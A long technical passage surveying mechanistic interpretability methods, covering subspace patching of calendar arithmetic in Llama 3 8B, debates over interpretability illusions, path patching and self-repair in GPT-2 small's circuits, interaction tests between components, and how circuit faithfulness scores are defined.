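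Suppose the base prompt asks for two months after April and the source prompt asks for six months after October. If the subspace carries only the month, the patched model should count two months from October and answer December. Interchange accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the patched model gives the predicted answer. Feucht and colleagues trained each subspace on 3,584 pairs and tested it on 512 others. The subspaces had at most 16 dimensions out of 4,096.

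Just before the MLP in layer 18, subspace swaps were 97.5 per cent accurate for the offset and 93.4 per cent for the month (the paper's main text puts both at over 95). Just after that MLP, accuracy for the month was about 80 points lower, and a subspace for the answer reached 85.2 per cent. Weekdays and hours followed the same pattern. The layer-18 MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs. The evidence is less clear for plain sums, where swaps were 96.6 per cent accurate for the sum after the MLP but only 62 and 64 per cent for the operands before it.

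Llama could also have combined them by rotating August six places around a circle of twelve months, landing directly on February. Earlier work had found that language models arrange the months in such a circle, and Feucht and colleagues found one at the month's own token. At the last token, however, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the answer had become patchable.

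The model's errors are also evidence against rotation, because on a circle, passing December should be no harder than passing any other month. Every answer was right when the month's number plus the offset was at most 12, but accuracy was 55 per cent when the sum was greater than 12.

### Patching 6 + 8 into a question about months

If the month task uses ordinary addition, the model should represent the same sum for "6 + 8 =" as for "six months after August". To test this, Feucht and colleagues merged the answer subspaces of the two tasks and patched the merged subspace from one task into the other, without further training.

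Patching from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months at layer 18 should make the model answer February, because 14 is two more than 12. Such patches produced the expected month about as often as the model answers ordinary month questions correctly. Across months, weekdays and hours, they succeeded at least 40 per cent of the time. The patched model never answered "14" to a month question, and it had more trouble with larger sums, as it does without a patch.

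In the other direction, they patched from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and the predicted answer was 14. More than 60 per cent of these patches transferred the sum, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. None made the model answer with a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but the patches produced 3 and 15 respectively, so the subspace holds the sum before the model converts it to a month.

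On questions the model gets wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, the patch still transferred the right sum (here 30) in 63 per cent of cases. Many errors therefore seem to arise when the model converts a correct sum into a month.

The answers that are 100 too high are harder to explain. Patching from "six months after August" raises the probability of 114 as well as 14, and sometimes 114 ranks first. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the patch doesn't supply a hundreds digit because questions about months never need one, but they did not test this. The periods they found for Llama are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These all divide 100, which means 14 and 114 share a point on every circle, so the model must distinguish them by something else, such as the line in the helix account.

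The weekday results are weaker evidence than those for months because Feucht and colleagues chose how to number the days partly to fit the results. When they counted Monday as 1, patches from weekday questions into sums gave answers 4 too high. They then assumed the same shift when patching in the other direction, and it predicted the results reasonably well. In a later experiment, however, numbering the days from Saturday as 0 worked best. They acknowledge that they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

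### The 28 neurons that add

To find the neurons responsible, they searched the layer-18 MLP for neurons that write mainly into the subspace for the sum. They scored each neuron by dividing the length of its output vector's projection onto the subspace by the vector's full length. They set the threshold at 0.4 by eye, and 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer, passed it. The same search on the month, weekday and hour tasks found only neurons from this set, with one exception.

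The table shows how changing neurons in this MLP affected accuracy, with the rest of the model left intact. For the first three tasks, it covers offsets of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | All other neurons zeroed | The 28 zeroed | Signs of the 28 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% |
| weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% |
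| addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% |

Zeroing 28 neurons did far more harm than zeroing the thousands of others in the layer. Zeroing the others caused additional errors on plain sums, mostly when both operands were large, so the search may have missed some neurons with long periods.

The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For example, the activation of a period-5 neuron repeats each time the sum grows by 5, and the neuron writes to the period-5 circle. The vectors from one group add up to a point near the right position on its circle. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and zeroing only these two moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

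In the clock-time task, seventeen of the neurons each have one reading that mainly follows the hour and another that mainly follows the offset, and the gated MLP multiplies the two. The Clock algorithm needs products of this kind, but Feucht and colleagues have not shown that the neurons compute the cosine formula. On plain sums, both readings respond to both operands.

They also tried to control the answer directly through the circles. They trained linear probes on plain additions to read the sine and cosine of the sum, then used the probes' directions to change the sum in the other tasks. For "What month is four months after March?", where the sum is 7, setting every angle to its value for 6 should give June. On average, the probability moved to the intended answers.

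The steering required making the circles ten times their usual size. Even then, it worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". Feucht and colleagues take the need for such a large increase as a sign that the circles at layer 18 do not fully control what later layers do. The tenfold increase also produces activations unlike any in an ordinary run, so the steering is weaker evidence than the transfers of how the model normally works.

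### How a subspace patch can mislead

Even a patch of normal size can create a state that never occurs in normal runs. Suppose an activation has two parts, x₁ and x₂, and the model's output is x₂. In normal runs, x₂ is always 0, and x₁ is +1 or −1 depending on the prompt, but no later component uses x₁. The activation is (1, 0) on the source prompt and (−1, 0) on the base prompt.

Now patch along the direction (1, 1)/√2. The source's coordinate in that direction is 1/√2 and the base's is −1/√2, a difference of √2. Adding √2 times the direction to the base gives

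(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The patch changes the output from 0 to 1, even though x₁ has no effect on the output and x₂ is 0 for every prompt. The difference in x₁ between prompts causes the patch to make x₂ nonzero, which never happens in normal runs. The change in output is therefore not evidence that the model stores the difference between the prompts in the patched subspace. Patching the whole activation would give (1, 0) and leave the output at 0.

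In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion and look for it in GPT-2 small. In their task, a sentence mentions Mary and John together, then stops just before naming the person John gave something to. The model correctly continues with "Mary", using information about which name came first. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information to the last token, and later heads read it there. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these heads, but earlier research had found that it contributes little.

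Such an MLP has many directions like x₁. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per MLP but only 768 dimensions in its residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations cannot affect the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction among the neurons of this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then removed the part of the MLP direction that later components cannot read, and the part of the residual-stream direction that the three main heads using the information cannot read. The first measure in the table is the average fall in the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A fall of more than 100 per cent means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

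| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| the whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| the direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same direction, readable part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| the whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| the direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same direction, readable part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the direction in the MLP had a clear effect even though patching the whole MLP did not. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the model's output on its own. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so that direction cannot reflect anything the MLP learned.

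They found a similar pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They see these cases as a normal result of how networks spread information over many neurons. Activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect later components, so even a good direction will usually contain a part that has no effect on them.

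To show that the check can reject a correct direction, Wu and colleagues used a small network that Makelov and colleagues had built. For an input x, its hidden values are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. Only the third value carries the input to the output, so the correct direction is (0, 0, 1). The readable part of that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patched along this part from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction failed the check.

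However, the failure depends on the vector's length. Subspace patching normally uses a direction of length 1, and the readable part is shorter. If we scale it to length 1, the output is 5 and the right direction passes the check, although Wu and colleagues expected scaling to increase the loss. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes too, so the check doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network. It does work in the two-part example above, where the readable part of (1, 1)/√2 is x₂ and patching x₂ alone changes nothing.

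Their objections to the experiments are stronger. They consider an interchange accuracy of 4 per cent a failure to find the variable at all, and report that DAS reached around 85 per cent in their own work on another model. The logit measure can also exaggerate small changes. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure drops by about 50 per cent even though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure, arguing that several components often share a signal, so three components that each had this much effect could together change the answer.

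In their experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer for that pair, and would probably fail on other facts. They argue that DAS should be trained on many examples and tested on new ones. This is a good reason to discount the experiment on facts, but it doesn't explain why a direction in the MLP of GPT-2 small worked better than the whole MLP on names and sentences that weren't used in training.

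### Telling harmless departures from harmful ones

The search can also mislead if it is too flexible. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently flexible mapping from activations to variables can align any network with any algorithm. Such a mapping can do the computation itself, and we then learn nothing about the network from a perfect match. DAS avoids this extreme case because it can only choose linear directions, but the misleading directions in GPT-2 are linear too.

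Liu and Chen also build on work by Grant and colleagues, who showed that common interventions routinely push activations outside their normal range. Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later components, and pernicious if it activates a route that the model never uses by itself. In a real model, no one knows in advance which successful interventions depend on pernicious shifts. Liu and Chen therefore added hidden routes to four models with up to 7 billion parameters. These routes were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions had depended on them. The tasks were subject–verb agreement and choosing between "he" and "she".

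On the pronoun task, measuring how far a patched activation lies from normal ones was worse than guessing at detecting successes through a hidden route. The two distance measures used in earlier work scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. Patched activations that succeeded through a hidden route were often closer to normal than those that succeeded genuinely, perhaps because a small push was enough to trigger the route.

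Liu and Chen had more success with a test of what happens after the patch. They reran the patched model while holding every later neuron they monitored within its range in normal runs that give the same answer. If the preference for that answer shrinks a lot, the preference depended on abnormal activity. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden route pushed individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A version that also checks combinations did better in several cases, but not reliably.

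DAS readily found the hidden routes. When it was trained on a model with the more visible kind of route, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task depended on those routes. The share was at most 7 per cent on subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the natural signal is strong. A penalty for abnormal activity in later layers reduced the share on the pronoun task in GPT-2 from nearly all to under 5 per cent.

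In the original models, without planted routes, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The exceptions came from Qwen2.5-7B when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the most important directions. About 30 per cent of the few interventions that then succeeded on subject–verb agreement showed signs of a hidden route. The low figures for standard interventions are reassuring, but they don't rule out hidden routes, because the test detected almost none of the planted routes that kept each neuron in range.

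### How far the transfer test answers these worries

A hidden route is unlikely to explain the transfers between months and sums. Feucht and colleagues trained each subspace on one task, and that training didn't reward turning 14 into February or getting 14 out of a question about August. An accidental route would have to give the right result for many different sums and in both directions. With so few linear directions, the mapping is also unlikely to be doing the arithmetic itself.

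The location of the patches also helps. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to illusions than the inside of an MLP, because everything that earlier layers contribute at the last token passes through it. Illusions can still occur there, since Liu and Chen also patched the residual stream and DAS still found their hidden routes.

The transfers show that an ordinary question about months produces the sum, and that later layers can turn a sum into a month. They don't show that the model relies on this sum when no one intervenes. The best evidence that it does comes from zeroing the 28 neurons, which cut accuracy on months from 81.3 to 36.8 per cent without patching any subspace. Feucht and colleagues did use a DAS subspace to select the neurons, but a misleading subspace would be unlikely to pick out so few neurons with such a large effect. The model's errors on questions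 that run past December, which occur without any intervention, also fit a separate step that converts the sum into a month.

The answers of 114 suggest that patching from a month question into a sum leaves the model in a state that ordinary addition rarely produces. Feucht and colleagues do not report whether later neurons stayed within their normal range. Liu and Chen's test could check this by patching in 6 + 8 while holding the neurons after layer 18 to the ranges they have when the model answers "February" without a patch. If holding them there changed the answer, the transfer would depend on abnormal activity. If the answer stayed the same, the neurons could still be active in an abnormal combination, even with each one in its normal range.

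## GPT-2 small: testing connections between components and pairs of components

Patching a component also changes the input to every later component that reads its output. The change in the answer therefore combines the component's direct contribution to the output with its indirect effect through later layers. Path patching separates the two by changing only what one component sends to another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) developed it into a general way to test claims about which parts of a model produce a behaviour.

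Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested connections between components of GPT-2 small on a task close to arithmetic. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model usually continues with a two-digit number above 32. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Numbering starts at 0 for both, so head 9.1 is head 1 in layer 9.

### Patching one connection

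GPT-2 reads "1732" as two tokens, "17" and "32", and its answer is a single two-digit token. Many answers are acceptable, so Hanna and colleagues scored the model by its total probability for years after the start year, minus its total probability for all other years:

score = Σ p(y > 32) − Σ p(y ≤ 32)

On 10,000 prompts with various nouns and start years, GPT-2 small scored 81.7 per cent on average.

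In the source prompts, the start year ended in 01. To test whether MLP 10 contributes to the output directly, Hanna and colleagues changed only its term in the final residual stream at the last token:

h = r + m(1732) becomes h = r + m(1701)

Here m is MLP 10's output, and r is everything else in the stream. Layer 11 still reads the original m(1732), so r stays the same. After the patch, MLP 10 contributes as if the war had begun in 1701, which should also favour the wrong years from 02 to 32. If the score falls, MLP 10 was directly raising it.

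Testing the route from MLP 10 through MLP 11 requires the opposite change. MLP 11 receives m(1701) and its new output goes into the final stream, while MLP 10's direct contribution to that stream remains m(1732).

### From the start year to the answer

Hanna and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Of all the heads and MLPs, MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the direct connections to the output that mattered most. To find the heads that bring the start year to the last token, they patched the connections into each MLP. MLP 11 relied mostly on the three MLPs before it. MLP 9 also relied on head 9.1, and MLP 8 on six heads in layers 5 to 8.

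These heads attend from the last token to the "32". Through the logit lens, their outputs favour "32" itself over every other token in the vocabulary. MLPs 9 and 10 then favour the years after 32, and MLP 11 favours roughly the first 50 of them. MLP 8's output shows no preference for later years, so its role is unclear from the logit lens alone, but path patching helps to explain it. The table shows how far performance fell when Hanna and colleagues patched each MLP's direct connection to the output, or its connections through later MLPs.

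| Component | Direct connection patched | Connections through later MLPs patched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

Testing the connections separately shows that MLP 8 mainly provides input to later MLPs, while MLP 10 mainly writes the answer. Patching whole components would only have shown that all three MLPs matter. The connection tests don't show what information MLP 8 provides. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) later used learned features to trace the computation on one of these prompts and also found a route through head 9.1 to MLP 10.

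Hanna and colleagues then patched the direct contribution of each of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons, and most had almost no effect. Each neuron writes a fixed vector, so no single neuron can move the cutoff from 32 to 57 when the start year changes. The ten most important neurons together roughly computed greater-than, much as the heuristic neurons in Llama 3 8B combine to produce an answer.

In a test of the whole circuit, its connections received the normal prompts and the rest of the model received the 01 prompts. The score was 72.7 per cent, close to the full model's 81.7 per cent. Swapping the two sets of prompts lowered the score to −36.6 per cent. A negative score makes sense if the circuit controls the answer, because a start year of 01 makes the model favour the years soon after 01, most of which come before the real start year.

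The circuit also explains some of GPT-2's mistakes. When a prompt gives the year a war ended and asks when it started, the model still predicts a later year, using the same circuit. On "17YY is smaller than 17", where YY stands for two digits, the circuit could have produced a correct answer, but GPT-2 used other components and always repeated YY.

Both sets of prompts require a two-digit year as the answer, so path patching can't find the components that detect that the answer should be a year. It is also unclear how the circuit represents the start year. The heads' outputs are ordered by start year, but when Hanna and colleagues removed all linearly readable information about the year from these outputs, the score fell only to 64.7 per cent.

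### The circuit for naming the indirect object

Wang and colleagues had developed path patching on the name task that Makelov and colleagues later used to look for misleading subspaces. A typical prompt begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and stops after "John gave a drink to", so the right answer is "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, by 3.56 on average. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads, which works roughly as follows:

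1. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has occurred before.
2. The S-Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) bring this information to the last token. The S stands for "subject", here John.
3. The Name Mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend mostly to Mary and copy her name to the output.

Two Negative Name Movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, do the opposite of the Name Movers and lower the logit of the name they attend to.

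The connection between steps 2 and 3 runs through the Name Movers' queries, which determine where these heads attend. Wang and colleagues patched only what the S-Inhibition heads send to those queries, using values from sentences with three unrelated names. The Name Movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-Inhibition heads therefore affect the answer by changing which name the Name Movers copy.

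### Self-repair

Path patching showed that the three Name Movers have the largest direct effects in favour of the right name. Wang and colleagues expected the circuit to fail without them, but ablating all three lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent because other heads then supplied the name. The researchers used the term Backup Name Movers for the eight of these heads with the largest direct effects after the ablation.

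Later components often compensate in this way, and researchers call it self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Removing it changes its direct effect by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. An ablation score of 0.2 would therefore understate the head's contribution.

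*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured self-repair in the name circuit. Removing the three Name Movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the increase helped preserve the answer. Removing the Name Movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

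Self-repair also occurs outside this task. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary text and found that, for many heads in the later layers, subsequent components compensated for the loss. The repair was usually partial and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

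#### How a model compensates

Some self-repair occurs because later components stop counteracting the removed one. For example, if a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the two Negative Name Movers account for 39 per cent of the self-repair in the name circuit.

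Normalisation also contributes, although it is not specific to the task. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the remaining components contribute slightly more to the logits. If the divisor shrinks by 2 per cent, a logit of 15 from those components rises by about 0.3. In Rushing and Nanda's measurements, this effect made up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they treat as a rough guide. They recommend either holding the normalisation fixed or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the stream most.

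The mix of causes behind self-repair depends on the model and on how much is ablated. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that self-repair in GPT-2 XL restored 0.97 logits after ten heads were ablated. Components other than the suppressing heads supplied 0.51 of this, and their share grew with larger ablations. Compensation also appeared in Pythia-410M when the heads stayed active but their weights were compressed to 4 bits.

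The cause of self-repair is less clear. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. Rushing and Nanda speculate that layers repeatedly improve a running prediction, and that a later head does a job if no earlier head has done it.

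#### Whether the backups were idle

Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent repair reflects opposition already present in the intact model, rather than backup components that wait until another one fails. They also tested the name circuit, where seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach changed their contribution in proportion to the signal removed, all in the direction that opposed the change. If a head switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise. The proportional response supports their account for those seven heads, though their main experiments were on a different task.

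Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found that three of the eight backups, heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, contributed about the same amount with or without the Name Movers, so they seem to be ordinary contributors. But when the Name Movers were gone, the effect of head 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 changed from harming the answer to helping it.

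These findings leave open how much of self-repair involves components that become newly active. Either way, a small drop after ablation does not prove that a component was idle. One remedy is to ablate the known heads first and then look for others whose effect has grown. Gong and colleagues ranked the remaining 141 heads this way. A documented backup ranked above another head 94.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.5 per cent for the best method they tested that used only the intact model. When they instead ablated other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 per cent.

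The method was less precise on other mechanisms. Its ranking agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank agreement was only 0.123, where 1 would be perfect. The experimenter also has to know which heads to remove first.

### When an effect depends on another component

Self-repair is one example of a wider problem, which is that a component's measured effect can depend on the state of the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show this by comparing the two directions of patching. Patching corrupted values into head 9.9 during a clean run lowered the logit difference by 0.294, while restoring the head's clean values in a corrupted run raised it by 2.575. The gap of 2.281 is the interaction between the head and the rest of the model. Head 9.9 ranks as the most important head in the model when measured by restoring clean values, but only twelfth when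 measured by patching in corrupted ones.

The AND and OR arrangements are simple examples of such interactions. On the greater-than task, the rankings of GPT-2 small's heads also differed quite a lot between the two directions, with a rank correlation of 0.51, and in GPT-2 XL the correlation was only 0.10. The rankings were much closer when the two prompts were very similar. In subject–verb agreement, where one word changes between singular and plural, the correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.996.

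Kadu and colleagues ask whether separate measurements of components still hold when researchers combine them into a circuit. For example, patching a head may move the logit difference by 0.5, but by a different amount after an earlier head has changed. Patching one component at a time often cannot show whether this happens.

Suppose, for example, that component B normally copies component A, so b = a, and both start at 0. Two rival accounts of the output are y = a + b and y = a + b + a(b − a).

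| Intervention | a | b | a + b | a + b + a(b − a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| patch A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| patch B to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| patch A to 1, hold B at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Patching A alone leaves b equal to a, and patching B alone leaves a at 0. The extra term a(b − a) is zero in both cases, whatever value the experimenter inserts, so more patches of the same kind can't distinguish the accounts. Setting A to 1 while holding B at 0 can, because it makes the term −1.

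The accounts also disagree about B. When A is 0, raising B from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output on either account. When A is 1, it still adds 1 on the simpler account, but it adds 2 on the other, where the output goes from 0 to 2. Kadu and colleagues measure the change in B's effect with four runs:

T = y(1, 1) − y(1, 0) − y(0, 1) + y(0, 0)

For the simpler account, T is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so the effect carries over. For the other account, T is 2 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 1. Ordinary single-component patching gives y(0, 1) and y(0, 0) but usually omits the two runs in which the experimenter sets both components.

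### How much single patches miss in trained models

In a real model, B never follows A so exactly, and single patches provide at least a little information about the interaction. Kadu and colleagues measured how much in their 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. They summarised each layer's output as one number, how much it favoured one answer token over another. They used these numbers to calculate the interaction that single patches should be worst at detecting, which corresponds to a(b − a) in the example.

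In 171 of the runs, joint patching made this interaction over ten times more visible in mean square, or over three times in size. In 180 runs, the advantage also exceeded that of 95 per cent of randomly chosen interactions. Joint patching helped less where B followed A closely.

These figures describe what each experiment could detect. They don't show that the interaction exists in any of the models. Kadu and colleagues also planned the analysis after seeing the data, and many of the runs share prompts and tasks.

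### Testing carry-over in the name circuit

One experiment looked for an actual interaction by pairing each of the four S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, as A, with each of the three Name Movers, as B. Each run forced the outputs of both heads to chosen values and calculated T for 256 combinations of those values. Testing the 12 pairs on three prompts gave 36 runs, of which 31 were usable.

The Name Mover's effect changed very little. In the median run, T had a typical size of 0.007 logits, or 2.62 per cent of the Name Mover's usual effect. Some combinations deviated more, and the largest deviation in each run had a median of 17.4 per cent across runs.

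Kadu and colleagues then preregistered their criteria and repeated the test on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. For every template, the typical change was below 0.10 logits and below 1 per cent of the range over which the Name Mover's effect varied. The 0.10-logit limit was easy to meet because it was more than ten times the original result. The 1 per cent limit was stricter, but the range was about six times the usual effect in the first experiment, so this limit corresponds to roughly 6 per cent of the usual effect.

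The replication also included a comparison with early heads that have no known role in the task. Most of the changes for these heads were too small to distinguish reliably from rounding errors, so the comparison was inconclusive. The registered plan required every criterion to be met, so Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory. The result supports a claim about the size of the interaction on the states they tested, but not that these pairs of heads differ from unrelated ones.

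A flexible model fitted to ordinary single patches predicted T poorly. Its error was 7.45 logits in the median run, compared with 0.010 for guessing that T is zero. In this case, the two extra forward passes per combination were worth running.

Wang and colleagues found that S-Inhibition heads matter because they change where the Name Movers attend, and so which name the Name Movers write. The new test leaves out this connection because the experimenters forced the Name Mover's output. It instead measures whether that fixed output has the same effect on the answer after an S-Inhibition head changes.

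Interactions can be much larger when ablating an earlier head can change what later heads attend to and write. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating S-Inhibition head 8.6 under these conditions roughly halved the effects of both Negative Name Movers. For head 10.7, the effect went from −1.25 to −0.62. The small shift of 2.62 per cent therefore doesn't justify reusing a head's ordinary ablation score after changing an earlier head.

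## What a faithfulness score can and cannot tell about a circuit

The effects of individual components may not add up to their combined effect, so researchers also measure the faithfulness of a whole circuit by ablating everything outside it. Two studies of arithmetic in Llama 3 8B report faithfulness close to 1, but their definitions differ so much that the same circuit could score 0.9 under one and 0 under the other.

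### Logits kept and answers kept

Nikankin and colleagues, who described the bag of heuristics, divided the logit of the right answer by the highest logit of any token. Call the average of this ratio over all prompts NL:

faithfulness = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(model) − NL(nothing))

"Nothing" is the model with every component ablated. NL(model) is 1 because only prompts that the full model answers correctly were kept. The circuit scored 0.96.

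Mamidanna and colleagues instead measured the share of the model's correct answers that their subgraph also produced. On A + B + C, the share was 99.5 per cent.

Suppose a circuit gives the right answer a logit of 19 and a wrong answer a logit of 20, and NL(nothing) is 0.5. The ratio of the two logits is 19/20 = 0.95, so the logit score is (0.95 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.9. The answer count is 0, because the circuit answers wrongly.

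A prompt that the circuit solves scores 1 under both definitions, so they differ only in how they score misses. If every miss scored 0.9, as this one does, a circuit that solved only 60 per cent of the prompts would have a logit score of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. Nothing suggests that the circuit of Nikankin and colleagues made that many errors, but the score alone doesn't rule it out.

The logit ratio can also change when the model's behaviour doesn't. Adding 20 to every logit leaves all probabilities the same, but it changes the ratio from 19/20 to 39/40 and raises the score from 0.9 to 0.95.

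Counting correct answers avoids both problems, but it ignores how close a miss was and leaves out prompts that the full model gets wrong. A circuit that explains the model should also reproduce the model's mistakes, so it is better to count how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model.

Either kind of average can hide a group of prompts on which the circuit fails. For example, a circuit that failed on every sum whose tens digits add up to 9, about one sum in ten, could still reproduce 90 per cent of the model's answers. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which the published circuit for names in GPT-2 small fails systematically on some ordinary inputs. Results for each prompt, or at least for each type of sum, would reveal such failures.

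### Completeness and minimality

A high faithfulness score means little if the circuit contains nearly all of the model, because the whole model would score perfectly. Researchers therefore also check whether a circuit is minimal (it contains nothing unnecessary) and complete (it includes everything the model uses for the task).

The simplest measures are the circuit's share of the model's connections and the model's accuracy without the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues used both on a copying task, in which a sequence of tokens begins to repeat and the model must predict the next token. Across five Pythia models, the average circuit's share of the connections ranged from 30.9 per cent in the smallest model to 2.8 per cent in the largest. Without the circuit, the model gave no right answers in 69 of 75 cases and at most one in 225 in the other six.

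Accuracy would also fall to zero if the experimenter cut a single indispensable connection. The result therefore shows that the circuit contains something essential, but not that it is complete. Wang and colleagues set a stricter standard in their work on the name circuit. If C is the circuit, M the model and F the average logit difference, then removing the same components K from both should have the same result:

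F(C without K) ≈ F(M without K), for every subset K of C

A circuit without the backup heads could pass an ordinary faithfulness test but would fail this one. Because of self-repair, removing the three Name Movers barely harms the full model, but it would leave such a circuit with almost nothing to write the name. For minimality, Wang and colleagues required every component v to make a clear difference after the removal of at least one set K of other components:

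F(C without K) − F(C without K and v) is far from zero, for some K

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can test only a sample.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested a version of the name circuit that has 963 connections and gives the full model's answer on 99.0 per cent of prompts. They swapped some of its connections for ones from outside the circuit. The average was still 98.96 per cent after one swap, but fell to 94.7 per cent with 48 connections swapped and 66.2 per cent with 193. Many of the connections can therefore be replaced one at a time with little effect, but replacing a fifth of them at once greatly reduces agreement with the full model.

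Comparing a circuit with random circuits of the same size shows whether its score comes merely from the number of connections it keeps. All 75 copying circuits scored higher than each of 100 random ones. This test is easy to pass because randomly chosen connections seldom form a route from the input to the output. Versions of the original circuit with some connections swapped are harder to beat because they keep much of its route.

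### What the rest of the model contributes

A faithfulness score also depends on details of the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) surveyed the design choices in these tests and found that seemingly insignificant ones could change the scores considerably. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, summarises them as concluding that the scores reflect the researcher's choices as well as the circuit.

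One such choice is whether keeping a circuit means keeping only the selected connections from each head or everything the head sends out. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the two on the connections that their copying circuits shared. Keeping everything the heads sent out raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model, so a good score could come largely from connections that the search had not selected.

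Another choice is what value to substitute for each activation outside the circuit. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero (about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models). For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task well. They replaced each activation outside the circuit with its average over the whole training distribution, rather than with its value on a paired prompt.

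For testing a complete circuit, replacing a component's value with an average has an advantage over patching. In one task, the model must close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, depending on how the string began. Two paired prompts would differ only in the type of mark. A component that detects that a string is open would have the same value on both, so patching could not show that the model needs it. An average over all kinds of code also removes the information that a string is open, so the circuit has to include the component. Gao and colleagues found a circuit for this task with 12 nodes and 9 connections. Across their tasks, removing only the circuit from the model severely damaged performance.

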